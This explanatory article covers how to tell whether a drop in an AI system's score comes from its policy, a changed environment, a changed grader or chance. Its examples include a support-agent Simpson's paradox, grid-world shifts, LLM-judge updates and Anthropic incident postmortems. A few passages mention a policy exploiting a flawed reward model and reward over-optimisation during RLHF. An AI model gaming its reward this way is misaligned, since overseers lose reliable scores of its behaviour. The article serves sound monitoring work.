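# Setting rewards for AI systems when a drop in performance may come from a changed environment

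## What a performance score contains and how the environment changes it

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by scoring the results of its actions and making actions that lead to high scores more likely. Robots, recommendation systems and the language models behind chat assistants all learn partly in this way. The method works only if the score reflects how well the system acted, but once a system is in use, the score also depends on its environment. It can fall because customers bring harder problems, a software tool the system relies on starts to fail, or the people who grade its answers adopt a stricter standard. Someone then has to decide how much of the fall should count against the system when it is next trained.

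A system's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose its actions, and training changes the policy. A *reward* is the number given for a single step or outcome. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode, or one complete run of the task, such as a support conversation from first message to last. (Many textbooks shrink later rewards by a constant factor for each step of delay before adding them.) The *environment* is everything outside the policy that affects the outcome, including tasks, users, tools and other agents.

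Performance therefore depends on two things at once. Write V(π, E) for the return that policy π earns on average in environment E. Nobody sees V itself. An operator sees a score, which comes from a *measuring instrument*: a test set, a human grader, a reward model (a second model that has learned to imitate human ratings), or the harness, the software that runs the system through its tests. So:

score = V(π, E), as the instrument reads it, plus chance

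A score that falls from one month to the next may have fallen because of the policy, the environment, the instrument or bad luck.

A change in the environment can change the score even when the system stays the same. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes an agent whose expected return changes because the other learning agents around it have updated their policies, even though its own policy and the rules of the game stay fixed. *LLM-Driven Stationarity-Aware Expert Demonstrations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Mobile Systems* (2025) attributes a bias in learning to the same kind of update. The agent's estimates go wrong because it is hard to tell whether a fluctuation in reward came from its own actions or from the other agents' new policies.

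For a fixed policy π, the environment's effect is exactly V(π, E₂) − V(π, E₁). *Sample Efficient Experience Replay in Non-stationary Environments* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines the same quantity for each action, as its expected return in the new environment minus its expected return in the old one. But deployed systems usually change while the environment is changing. *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) describes Cursor Tab, a code-completion tool that handles over 400 million requests a day and learns from whether programmers accept its suggestions. Releasing a model and collecting the data for the next one takes an hour and a half to two hours, so both π and E can change several times within a working day.

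A long-run average can hide how an agent's performance changes over time. *Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance* (Fujimoto, Suetterlein and colleagues, 2024) describes three hypothetical agents under slowly worsening conditions, each with an average return of 10. One holds steady, one declines a little, and one starts as the best of the three and ends as the worst.

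### Input-mix shift and conditional shift

A *distribution shift* is a change in how often a system encounters each kind of case, or in how likely each outcome is for a given kind of case. Let X be the kind of case and Y the outcome. In an *input-mix shift*, which most of the literature calls covariate shift, P(X) changes while P(Y | X) stays the same. For example, more customers ask about refunds, but refund questions are as hard to answer as before. In a *conditional shift*, or concept shift, P(Y | X) changes. The answer that used to settle a refund question now fails, perhaps because the company has rewritten its refund rules. *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) makes the same distinction. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) uses it to separate the causes of a drop in performance. In one example, a model that predicts employment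 is trained on data from West Virginia and then used in Maryland. Part of the drop can come from Maryland having a different population, and part from similar people having different outcomes there.

Those works deal with models that predict. A system that acts needs a narrower definition of conditional shift, because its own actions help produce Y. If a support agent starts giving better answers, P(Y | X) rises even if the environment has not changed. For acting systems, a conditional shift is therefore a change in the outcome of *the same action* on the same kind of case.

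*A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (2026) distinguishes virtual drift from real drift with the example of a robot that earns 10 points for touching a certain object. If someone introduces a new object that the robot should leave alone, the drift is virtual, because the mix of inputs has changed but everything the robot learned about the old object still holds. If touching the old object now brings a punishment, the drift is real, because the earlier lesson has become false. The guide also points out that learning itself produces virtual drift, since a robot that acts differently sees different things. A change in the inputs is therefore weak evidence that the outside world has changed.

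### Five places where a shift can enter

An acting system goes through several stages at every step, and a shift can enter at any of them. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, write the probability of one step as a product:

p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) · p(o | s) · p(a | s, o) · p(s′ | s, a) · p(r | s, a, s′)

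From left to right, the factors describe the world's state s, the system's observation o of it, the action a the system picks, the world's move to a new state s′, and the reward r that follows. Each factor can change. The state factor counts separately only at the start of an episode, because every later state comes out of the transition before it.

To show the five changes in isolation, Wibowo and colleagues built a grid world of 30 by 30 cells with ten obstacles and one goal. The agent moves one cell at a time and sees only a small square around itself. Three standard learning algorithms (DQN, A2C and PPO) trained in it for 400 episodes. After episode 250, they changed only one of the five factors and let the learning continue. The last column below adds an invented counterpart from customer support.

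| Where the shift enters | Grid world before | Grid world after | Counterpart in customer support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial states, p(s₀) | Agent starts on the bottom side | Agent starts on the right side | More conversations open with a hard problem |
| Transitions, p(s′ \| s, a) | Obstacles stand still | Obstacles move one cell per step | The refund tool now demands a second approval |
| Rewards, p(r \| s, a, s′) | −0.0001 per move, −10 for an obstacle, +10 for the goal | −0.1 per move, −1 for an obstacle, +1 for the goal | The operator begins to penalise long conversations |
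| Observations, p(o \| s) | True local view | View displaced by one cell along both axes | The customer's account data load in the wrong fields |
| Policy implementation, p(a \| s, o) | Agent acts on exact action scores | Agent acts on rounded action scores | The same model runs at lower numerical precision |

A shift is a change in the rule that generates a factor. Obstacles that have always moved by one cell per step constantly produce new scenes, but a shift occurs only when someone replaces that rule with another.

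The reward row shows that a raw return depends on the reward scheme as well as the agent's behaviour. The same 40-move walk to the goal without a collision earns about +10 under the old rewards and −3 under the new ones. Wibowo and colleagues therefore compared the agents by success rate.

Wibowo and colleagues' results suggest that the size of a performance drop is unlikely to reveal the source of a shift. DQN succeeded in 96% of episodes just before the change. Over the 150 episodes after it, DQN averaged 44% with the displaced view and 80% with the moving obstacles. PPO showed the opposite order, going from 73% to 76% with the displaced view and to 46% with the moving obstacles. These are means over five runs that varied widely, so small differences should not be relied on, but the reversal is large. PPO's success also rose from 73% to 81% after the switch to rounded action scores. PPO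 was still learning, which hid the damage until it was compared with a PPO run without any shift, which did better still. Wibowo and colleagues state that a detected fall in performance establishes neither that a shift occurred nor which component changed, and they leave the diagnosis of unknown shifts as an open problem.

The way success is measured also affects how a drop appears in the score. The success rate is a moving average over the preceding 50 episodes, so a single failed episode can lower it by at most two percentage points. DQN's success rate was down 1.6 points at the first reading after the view changed, but its runs later fell to a low of 17% on average.

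Two shifts can also hide each other. Suppose an agent starts on the left side of a room 70% of the time, and its camera shows the true side. Then someone lowers that share to 30% and mirrors the camera image. The agent still observes "left" 70% of the time, so a log of its first observations looks the same as before, even though two of the five factors have changed. The mismatch becomes visible only when the agent moves and the image shifts in the wrong direction.

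The two basic kinds of shift map loosely onto this scheme. A new ticket mix is a change in initial states, while changed transitions and rewards are conditional shifts. A fault in observation fits neither kind well, because the case and its correct answer stay the same and only what the system sees changes. Other lists are longer, and the one in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026) includes a change in who or what collected the data that the system learns from. That change affects how reliable the system's evidence is, but Wibowo and colleagues would count it as a shift only if one of the five rules had also changed.

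Policy implementation differs from the other four because the system acts worse even though its trained parameters stay the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three infrastructure bugs that degraded the answers of Claude, the company's language model, between August and early September 2025. One bug sent some requests to the wrong kind of server. It affected 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model at first, and 16% in the worst hour after a routine load-balancing change. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The third, a compiler bug, could drop the most probable next word from consideration, and is the most similar of the three to the rounding in the grid world.

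A similar thing happened in March and April 2026 to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* lists three causes: a lower default for how long the model reasons, a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from a session, and an instruction to keep answers short. In one later test, the instruction alone lowered performance by 3%. Training the model to avoid those weeks' failures would have been the wrong fix. Whether such an instruction belongs to the system or to its environment depends on where the operator draws the boundary, which should be decided before assigning blame. Wibowo and colleagues treat the system's memory as part of the policy, which would make the deletion of reasoning an implementation fault.

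Knowing where a change entered does not tell us what caused it. Behdin and colleagues sort the causes into four groups: the system's own past actions, outside forces such as seasons or ageing hardware, goals that people revise, and situations that training never covered. Their example of the first is the ride-hailing company Lyft, whose matching program moves a driver across town with each assignment and so changes which drivers are available for the next request. Such a shift is *self-induced*, and it would be a mistake to treat it as an outside force.

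### Confounding, and a support agent that improved while its score fell

For example, an operator might retrain a language model that answers customer-support tickets, then compare the share of tickets it solved in the month before and the month after.

| | Month 1, old version | Month 2, new version |
|---|---|---|
| Easy tickets, share of all | 80% | 50% |
| Easy tickets, solved | 90% | 92% |
| Hard tickets, share of all | 20% | 50% |
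| Hard tickets, solved | 40% | 44% |
| All tickets, solved | 80% | 68% |

The totals follow from the rows above them: 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 40 = 80, and 0.5 × 92 + 0.5 × 44 = 68. The score fell by 12 points even though success rose by 2 points on easy tickets and by 4 on hard ones. A smaller increase in the share of hard tickets would also have hidden the improvement. At the new version's success rates, the total equals the old 80% when hard tickets make up a quarter of the work, and it falls below 80% when they make up more.

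Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. *Deconfounding Reinforcement Learning in Observational Settings* (2018) explains it with two treatments for kidney stones. Patients who took treatment *b* recovered more often overall, yet treatment *a* did better on both small and large stones.

The totals mislead because of *confounding*. A third factor confounds a comparison when it affects both the presumed cause and, by a separate path, the outcome. In the ticket example, the third factor is the month. It determined which version was running, because the operator retrained between months, and it also determined how hard the work was, which affected the score. Version and score therefore change together, and their association is not reliable evidence of what retraining did.

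Weekly rhythms do the same on a smaller scale. *Changing assignment weights with time-based confounders* (Unofficial Google Data Science Blog, 2020) describes a hypothetical personal-finance website that tests a new video feature. Its users' interest in personal finance differs between weekdays and weekends. If the share of visitors who get the feature also differs, the feature's apparent effect will partly reflect the day of the week.

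"Confounding" has a second meaning in reinforcement learning. *Breaking Habits* (2025) deals with "policy confounding", where an agent's own routine creates correlations that hold only along the paths it usually takes. The agent learns to use these correlations as shortcuts, which fail when it leaves those paths. In the ticket example, the correlation comes from the calendar, not from the agent's behavior.

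The table does not prove that retraining helped, because the old version answered only tickets from month 1 and the new version only tickets from month 2. Sorting the tickets into easy and hard accounts for only the one recorded difference between the months. A clearer help page published in month 2 could have raised both success rates even if the new version was no better than the old one. The tickets labeled "hard" may also have been easier in month 2 than in month 1. Confirming the apparent improvement requires a further test, such as running both versions on the same tickets.

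The ticket table is a simple case because performance on both kinds of ticket moved in the same direction. *De-paradox Tree* (2026) separates this pattern, in which the subgroups all move one way and the total moves the other, from one in which the subgroups move in different directions. If the new version had improved on easy tickets and got worse on hard ones, whether it was better overall would depend on the mix of tickets. *Simpson's Bias in NLP Training* (2021) adds a cause of reversal that does not involve change over time. Some metrics for language models are computed over a whole data set rather than averaged over its items, so a model can do better on the average item and still get a worse score on the set. Training that raises the average can therefore produce a model that scores worse on the metric its developers care about.

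### Two opposite errors

An operator who ties the reward to the total penalizes the support agent 12 points for a change in its customers. This is *blaming the system for the environment*. The harm depends on how training uses the score. If the operator keeps whichever version has the higher monthly total, the old version returns, even though it succeeds less often on both kinds of ticket. If the training procedure pools tickets from both months and has no record of which were hard, it credits the old version's habits for month 1's easy tickets and pushes the policy back towards those habits. An update that compares only different answers to the same ticket largely avoids the problem, because the ticket's difficulty is the same for every answer.

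Duan and colleagues measured how much a related confusion lowers performance. Many training procedures store past experience and replay it, giving priority to the steps where the system's prediction of its return was furthest off. In a stable environment, the system can learn the most from those steps. After the environment changes, old experience produces large errors merely because it is out of date, so the procedure keeps training the system on conditions that no longer exist. Duan and colleagues tested this on a simulated running robot by changing its friction and joint damping halfway through training. With no change, standard prioritised replay reached an average return of 11,835, and their own method, which estimates the environment's effect separately, reached 11,895. Under a mild change the figures were 10,267 and 11,790, and under an extreme one they were 5,204 and 9,856.

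The winning method's inventors ran the comparison themselves, with five runs, but the widening gap is what we would expect if stale errors hurt performance. The detector treats a change in the pattern of rewards as a sign that the environment has changed, but the justification for this assumes a fixed policy. The policy also changes during training, so a policy that suddenly got worse could trigger the detector too.

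The opposite error is *excusing the system by the environment*. Suppose that in the ticket example, month 2 still brings half easy and half hard tickets, but the new version solves only 85% of the easy ones and 35% of the hard ones. The total is now 60%, down by 20 points. The tickets did get harder, but an operator who stops at that explanation excuses the whole drop, even though the agent also lost 5 points on each kind of ticket. If the operator then adds the 20 points back to the reward before the next comparison of versions, the worse version scores the same as the better one. The operator then has no reason to replace it, and later training builds on its faults.

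People can wrongly excuse a system for a drop in performance without intending to. In both of its incidents, Anthropic found the first complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback. In 2025, the first bug appeared on August 5, but the company only began investigating towards the end of the month. Its tests had missed the bug, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Wrongly excusing a system is probably harder to catch than wrongly blaming it, because the corrected score looks level and doesn't prompt anyone to look for an explanation, as a falling score would.

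## Checking that the drop is real and the measuring instrument unchanged

An operator should rule out luck and a change in the measuring instrument before looking for a cause such as the harder tickets behind the support agent's 12-point drop. Luck is easier to check.

### Whether chance could explain the drop

A success rate varies from one sample of tickets to the next. Its standard error, the typical size of that variation, is √(p(1 − p)/n) for a success rate p and n independent tickets. To compare two months, we add the two variances and take the root. If the agent handled 500 tickets in each month, the standard error of the difference between 80% and 68% is

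√(0.80 × 0.20/500 + 0.68 × 0.32/500) ≈ 0.027, or 2.7 points.

The 12-point drop is then about 4.4 standard errors, which would almost never happen by chance. With 50 tickets a month, the standard error is 8.7 points and the same drop is about 1.4 standard errors. An unchanged agent with unchanged tickets would drop at least that much about once in twelve comparisons.

But support tickets are often not independent. One customer may send ten tickets about the same fault, and these tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose the 500 tickets come from 50 customers with ten tickets each, and the outcomes of any two tickets from the same customer have a correlation of 0.3. The variance is then 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 times as large, so the drop is 2.3 standard errors instead of 4.4.

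Very large samples have the opposite problem, because they can make a trivial drop statistically significant. With 50,000 independent tickets a month, a fall of half a point is about two standard errors, but few operators would retrain a system over it. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore tests whether the drop exceeds a tolerance the operator set in advance. With a tolerance of 5 points and 500 independent tickets a month, the drop in the ticket example exceeds the tolerance by 7 points, or about 2.5 standard errors. The paper covers clinical prediction models and excludes language models, but the same test works for any success rate.

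*Regression to the mean* can make a score fall when nothing has changed. An extreme score usually reflects some luck, so the next score tends to be closer to the average. Suppose an agent handles 50 tickets a month and its true success rate stays at 74%. Its monthly score has a standard error of 6.2 points, and the best of twelve monthly scores will be about 84% on average. If the operator uses that month as the standard, the following month will look about 10 points worse on average. The same happens when a developer tests twelve equally good versions on a small test set and releases the one with the highest score. Scoring the chosen version again on new tickets gives a fairer baseline. Similarly, an operator who restores an old version after an unusually bad month will probably see the score recover, whether or not the old version is better.

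Repeated checks cause false alarms too. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, twelve independent checks have a 46% chance of at least one. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, tested a common method of monitoring a language model that grades other models' answers. The method repeats a standard significance test at the 5% level whenever a new observation arrives. It raised a false alarm on 75% of the data streams in which nothing had changed. In streams with a change, 16 of its 60 alarms came before the change.

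Li's alternative works like a series of bets. The monitor starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and, at each observation, bets part of it that something has changed. If nothing has changed, the bets are fair, so the wealth has no tendency to grow, and the probability that it *ever* reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. An operator who waits for the wealth to reach 20 before raising an alarm can therefore check it after every ticket and still keep the overall false-alarm rate at or below 5%.

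There is no agreed standard for how large a drop to tolerate or how often to check. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) list the open problems but do not prescribe a test. The report, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4, draws on three workshops and 87 papers. It identifies detecting performance degradation and drift as a barrier to monitoring, and setting baselines and thresholds as a gap. Workshop participants asked how to tell when a model has become stale and how often to re-evaluate it. One also asked what happens to drift monitoring when its results lead quickly to interventions. This question applies to an operator who retrains on the score, because each retraining changes the system that the next score will measure.

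### A test for falling rewards in episodes

When a system earns a reward at every step of an episode, the rewards are usually correlated across steps, and some are much noisier than others. *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg and Mannor, 2021) presents a test for drops in such rewards. The test applies to a trained system whose policy stays fixed.

First, the operator records many episodes under normal conditions. These reference episodes show the average reward at each step, how much it varies, and how rewards at different steps vary together. The last two make up the covariance matrix Σ. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with episodes of 1,000 steps, Greenberg and Mannor found correlations that lasted for hundreds of steps.

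Next, the test computes a weighted sum of the new rewards X:

s = 1ᵀ Σ⁻¹ X

Here 1 is a column of ones, and multiplying by the inverse of Σ gives noisy steps less weight. Suppose an episode has two independent steps whose rewards have variances of 1 and 100, and a shift lowers both rewards by 1. The plain sum falls by 2, but its standard deviation is about 10, so the fall is only about 0.2 standard deviations. The test weights the steps by 1 and 0.01. The weighted sum falls by 1.01 and has a standard deviation of about 1, so the fall is about 1 standard deviation, five times as large as for the plain sum. Greenberg and Mannor prove that, for normally distributed rewards, no test with the same false-alarm rate detects such a uniform fall more often. Without that assumption, the weighted sum still does at least as well as the plain average once the record is long enough.

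The last step is to set the alarm threshold. Greenberg and Mannor draw whole episodes at random from the reference data and join them into a simulated monitoring period of 30 or 50 episodes. They run every planned check on this period and record the smallest p-value (a p-value is the probability of a result at least that low if nothing has changed). After many repetitions, they set the threshold so that only 5% of these smallest p-values fall below it. Drawing whole episodes preserves the correlations within them, and running every planned check accounts for the higher chance of a false alarm when checks are repeated.

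In three simulated tasks, Greenberg and Mannor's tests had a false-alarm rate close to the intended 5%. When they raised the control cost, a penalty on the agent's use of force, the tests detected the change in every run, usually within a few episodes. A test on the plain average did poorly, and on Pendulum, where the agent must keep a pendulum upright, it missed the change even when the penalty had tripled. In some HalfCheetah scenarios, the plain average worked better on the first 100 steps than on ten full episodes, because the later steps added more noise than information.

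The weighting can mislead when some rewards rise and others fall. When Greenberg and Mannor shortened the pendulum, their test raised alarms even though the average reward had gone up, because a few heavily weighted steps had got worse. Lengthening the pendulum had the opposite effect and could hide a real decline. Combining several tests, including one of the plain average, worked in every scenario they tried. The method also needs a lot of reference data. They used between 3,000 and 10,000 episodes per task, although 300 gave reasonable results on HalfCheetah. An operator with fewer episodes can instead reduce the noise in each one with a technique called AIVAT, which subtracts an estimate of luck. Every retraining changes the policy and so requires new reference episodes.

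Raising the control cost changed only how the agent's movements were scored. Rewards can therefore fall by far more than chance would explain even when neither the system nor its environment has changed.

### The test set

An operator can check the measuring instrument one part at a time, starting with the test questions. A dispute from 2023 shows how much the questions matter. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model. The first version of the paper reported that GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* called this "a complete reversal in apparent accuracy".

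All 500 numbers in the test of GPT-4 were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100% and one that always answered "composite" would have scored 0%. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed this out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* and tested the same models on 500 composite numbers. The March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite". Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that both versions were guessing, and that GPT-4's behaviour had changed but there was no evidence that it had lost an ability.

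Chen and colleagues then revised the test to include 500 primes and 500 composites. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, still a large drop but about a third of the original one. Their figures imply that the March version got about 70% of the composites right and the June version nearly all of them. We can use these rates to estimate how the two versions would have done on numbers picked at random from the same range, 1,000 to 20,000, where about 11% are prime.

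| Numbers in the test | March version | June version |
|---|---|---|
| Only primes | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| Half primes, half composites | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Picked at random (estimate) | about 73% | about 89% |

A comparison of the same two models can therefore show a collapse or an improvement, depending on the mix of questions. The June version would score higher on random numbers only because "composite" is usually the right answer.

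The two teams also used different composites, which probably explains much of their disagreement about the March version. Narayanan and Kapoor left out every composite with a factor below 30, about 95% of those in the range, to prevent shortcuts such as looking at the last digit. Chen and colleagues kept them, so more than half of their composites were probably even.

Part of the drop also came from the wording of the prompt. Chen and colleagues asked the models to think step by step. The March version wrote 638 characters on average and the June version wrote 4, usually just the answer. Without that instruction, accuracy on the balanced test was 59.6% in March and 51.0% in June, a drop of less than 9 points instead of 33.

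### A grader that changes

Many operators use a language model to grade another model's answers. If the company behind this judge updates it, scores can move even though the answers are just as good as before. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested three such updates by having the old and new versions score the same machine-learning research proposals. They describe a judge's score as

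score = g(w · z + b)

where z is the judge's assessment of a proposal on several criteria, such as soundness and novelty, w is the weight it gives to each, b is an offset, and g converts the result to the final scale.

If only b changes, all the scores move up or down together, and the operator can correct them with a simple conversion. The update from Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 mostly changed b, making the judge more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation. If w changes, some proposals change rank, and the operator has to score the old ones again because no conversion can restore their order. If g becomes flat, the judge gives nearly everything the same score. After the update from Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2, 93% of the proposals got the same score, and 59% of the selected top 30% changed. The new version still wrote specific comments on each proposal, so someone reading only the comments might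 not have noticed the problem.

These differences matter when a training step compares several answers to the same ticket. An equal change in all their scores cancels out, but a change in their order makes training favour different answers, and identical scores give it nothing to learn from. The direction of the change is also hard to predict. Two of the three judge updates made scores more lenient on average, although people often expect a newer judge to be stricter. A more lenient judge can hide a real decline in the system.

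To separate a change in the judge from a change in the system, Li uses an *anchor set*, a fixed collection of items with fixed human scores. While the system runs, the current judge regularly rescores a random anchor, and the monitor tracks the gap between the judge's score and the human one. The system never produces new answers for the anchors, so a shift in the gap means the judge has changed.

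Li runs this anchor monitor alongside another that watches live traffic. If only the live monitor raises an alarm, the verdict is "system". If the anchor monitor raises one before the live monitor, or within a set number of items after it, the verdict is "judge". In one experiment, Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, and the verdict was correctly "judge" in all 60 runs. In another, Li gave the judge a stricter prompt, which made the live scores fall too. The verdict was "judge" in 110 of 120 runs, and in all 240 runs when Li repeated the experiment on text summaries. If the judge has changed but the anchor monitor raises its alarm too late, the verdict will wrongly be "system".

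A verdict of "system" covers changes in the incoming items as well as in the quality of the answers, so it rules out the judge but does not show whether the policy or the environment changed. The verdict is "judge" even when both the judge and the system have changed, because Li's method is not designed to separate their effects. An operator who relies on that verdict alone could excuse a real decline in the system. Having people score a sample of recent answers would show whether the system got worse too.

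An anchor set can be fairly small. Zhang and Yang propose using about 200 scores to identify the kind of change a new judge has brought. They set the thresholds after seeing some of their data, but the procedure gave the matching diagnosis on two later pairs of judges. The anchors should also resemble the real work. Gemma 4 looked stricter than Gemma 3 by 0.30 standard deviations on the anchors, but by only 0.11 on a wider set of proposals, which could be chance. If a company changes its refund rules, people will have to relabel the anchors that depend on those rules.

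### A reward model outside its training data

A grader can become unreliable even if it stays the same. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the policy learns to earn high scores from a reward model, and its answers gradually become unlike those in the reward model's training data. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains why this causes errors. A reward model that cannot represent human preferences exactly learns the best approximation for the answers it was trained on. A different approximation would fit later answers better, and more data on the early answers will not provide it. High accuracy on a test set of old answers therefore does not guarantee accuracy on new ones, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) also points out.

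A fixed anchor set cannot detect this problem by itself, because the reward model keeps giving the old anchors the same scores. The operator also needs people to score some of the policy's recent answers. If the gap between the reward model's scores and the human scores stays stable on the old anchors but grows on recent answers, the policy has probably moved beyond what the reward model can judge.

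The damage may appear late in training. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares training runs with and without a controller that intervenes when the reward starts to depend too heavily on one aspect of an answer. The two sets of runs stayed within a point of each other during the first pass through the training data. Without the controller, the policy's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated comparison of models' answers, then fell between the second and fifth passes, by 9.35 points with a smaller reward model and 8.10 points with a larger one. The win rate kept improving in the runs with the controller.

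Training a policy does not always make its reward model less accurate. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) checks a reward against an answer key on 25,600 answers per run, all written by the policy while it was learning. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy for all 100 training steps. The run was short and used a small model on questions with known answers, but it shows that an operator should look for a gap between reward and accuracy that stays steady as the policy changes.

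Human labels are the expensive part of all these checks. Rao and colleagues list the lack of high-quality data with known correct answers as another barrier to monitoring. Without these labels, an operator can see that the grader's scores have changed but cannot tell whether the grader is right.

### The harness and the serving settings

The harness can change a score by presenting the same question differently. A chat model receives conversations in a format called a chat template, which uses special markers to show where each speaker's turn begins. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from reinforcement learning on language models, reports that when training and evaluation use different templates, the training reward rises while the evaluation score falls. A policy that exploits a flawed reward model can produce the same pattern, but an operator can recognize mismatched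 templates by formatting errors that rise in evaluation and stay at zero in training. The remedy is to record a digital fingerprint of the template for every run and to prepare training and evaluation prompts with the same code.

Serving settings cover everything between the trained model and the user, including the servers, the numerical precision and the way the software picks each word. Anthropic's three infrastructure bugs of 2025 were in this layer. The first sent requests to the wrong servers and had been active for almost three weeks when deployments on August 25 and 26 introduced the other two. Anthropic released fixes or reversed the changes between September 2 and 12, but the routing fix did not reach every platform until September 18.

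A real fault can barely change an average, as the routing bug shows. If a support agent normally solves 80% of its tickets, and such a bug at first makes it fail every ticket in an affected 0.8%, its overall score falls by only 0.64 percentage points. An operator comparing two months would need more than 30,000 tickets in each for that drop to reach two standard errors. Yet about 30% of the people who used Claude Code during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Some had many, because later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same server as the first. Comparing scores by server would have made the fault much easier to see than comparing them by month.

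The compiler bug was hard to reproduce because the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the result could change when engineers turned on debugging tools. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the bug until engineers removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying problem. Anthropic also said it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, and that its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. It has since decided to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve its users.

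The problems with Claude Code in 2026 came from changes to the product around the model. Anthropic gives these dates and explanations:

| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Why it got through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 | April 7 | Tests showed slightly worse results, which Anthropic accepted in return for faster answers |
| Bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning | March 26 | April 10 | It appeared only after a session had been idle for over an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce |
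| Instruction to keep answers short | April 16 | April 20 | The evaluations before release showed no decline, but a broader set later did |

Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general, inconsistent decline. Anthropic began to investigate in early March, but neither its evaluations nor its staff's own use of the product reproduced the problems at first. A test could miss the deletion bug, for example, if it ran each task from start to finish without a break, because it would never create an idle session, however many tasks it included. Many employees were also using a different build of Claude Code from the public one, and Anthropic has said more of them will now use the public version.

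### Where the system ends

None of the three changes to Claude Code altered the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Whether the system got worse in March 2026 therefore depends on what we count as the system. The new effort setting was a change in the environment if we count only the weights, but it is part of the policy if we count Claude Code as users receive it, because it helps determine how the product responds to a request.

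Both boundaries are useful, but for different decisions. Someone deciding whether to withdraw an update to Claude Code should judge the whole product, while someone deciding how to retrain the model should not penalise it for a bug that deleted its earlier reasoning. Anthropic found that its API, which lets other developers use the same models directly, was unaffected. This suggested that the fault was in the product rather than the models.

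The GPT-4 dispute partly involved a similar question. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguished what a model can do from what it does in response to a particular prompt. They also acknowledged that a change in behaviour can break a product built on the model even if the ability remains. Users who had built products on the March version had reason to say the service had got worse, even if a different prompt could have recovered the old results.

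A team that chooses the boundary between its system and the environment after seeing the scores can count a prompt that raises the score as part of the system and one that lowers it as part of the environment. Choosing the boundary also means deciding which results count. Anthropic lowered the effort setting to make Claude Code faster, so a score that measures only the quality of answers shows the loss in quality but not the gain in speed.

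It helps to keep one record of the agent and another of the instrument that measures it. For a language-model agent, the first covers the weights, system prompt, effort setting, memory handling, tools and serving software, and the second covers the test set, judge and harness. If either record changed between two months, the operator can restore the old settings one at a time and see whether the score recovers. Anthropic now plans something similar for Claude Code's system prompt. It will run a broad set of evaluations on each model whenever the prompt changes, and it will remove individual lines to measure their effect.

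## Running the old and the new system in the same conditions

Suppose the support agent's score fell from 80% to 68%, and the operator has ruled out luck and a changed grader. The 80% is the old version's score in month 1, and the 68% is the new version's score in month 2. To tell how much of the drop came from the policy and how much from the environment, the operator also needs to know how the old version would do in month 2 and how the new version would have done in month 1.

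### Four combinations of policy and environment

Assume for now that each version's success rate on easy and on hard tickets depends only on the version, so the months differ only in their mix of tickets. The old version would then have solved 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 40 = 65% of month 2's tickets, and the new version would have solved 0.8 × 92 + 0.2 × 44 = 82.4% of month 1's.

| | Old mix (20% hard) | New mix (50% hard) | Effect of the environment |
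|---|---|---|---|
| Old policy | 80% | 65% | −15 points |
| New policy | 82.4% | 68% | −14.4 points |
| Effect of the policy | +2.4 points | +3 points | |

Retraining helped under both mixes, and the harder tickets hurt both versions. The policy effect is 0.6 points larger under the new mix. This difference is the *interaction* between policy and environment:

V(π₂, E₂) − V(π₁, E₂) − V(π₂, E₁) + V(π₁, E₁) = 68 − 65 − 82.4 + 80 = 0.6

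The extra 0.6 points arise because retraining added 2 points more on hard tickets than on easy ones, and the share of hard tickets rose by 30 percentage points (0.3 × 2 = 0.6). The total change is 2.4 − 15 + 0.6 = −12 points. Whether the 0.6 counts towards the policy or the environment depends on which we change first in the calculation, and some methods average over both orders.

An interaction can be much larger. If the refund tool starts requiring a second approval, and only the new version has learned to request it, the two versions might perform equally well under the old conditions but very differently under the new ones. An operator choosing which version to run next month should use the policy effect in the environment the version will face, which is +3 points here.

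The same comparison also shows when the new version is worse than the old one. In the earlier example where the total fell 20 points to 60%, the harder tickets account for 15 points of the drop and the new policy for the other 5.

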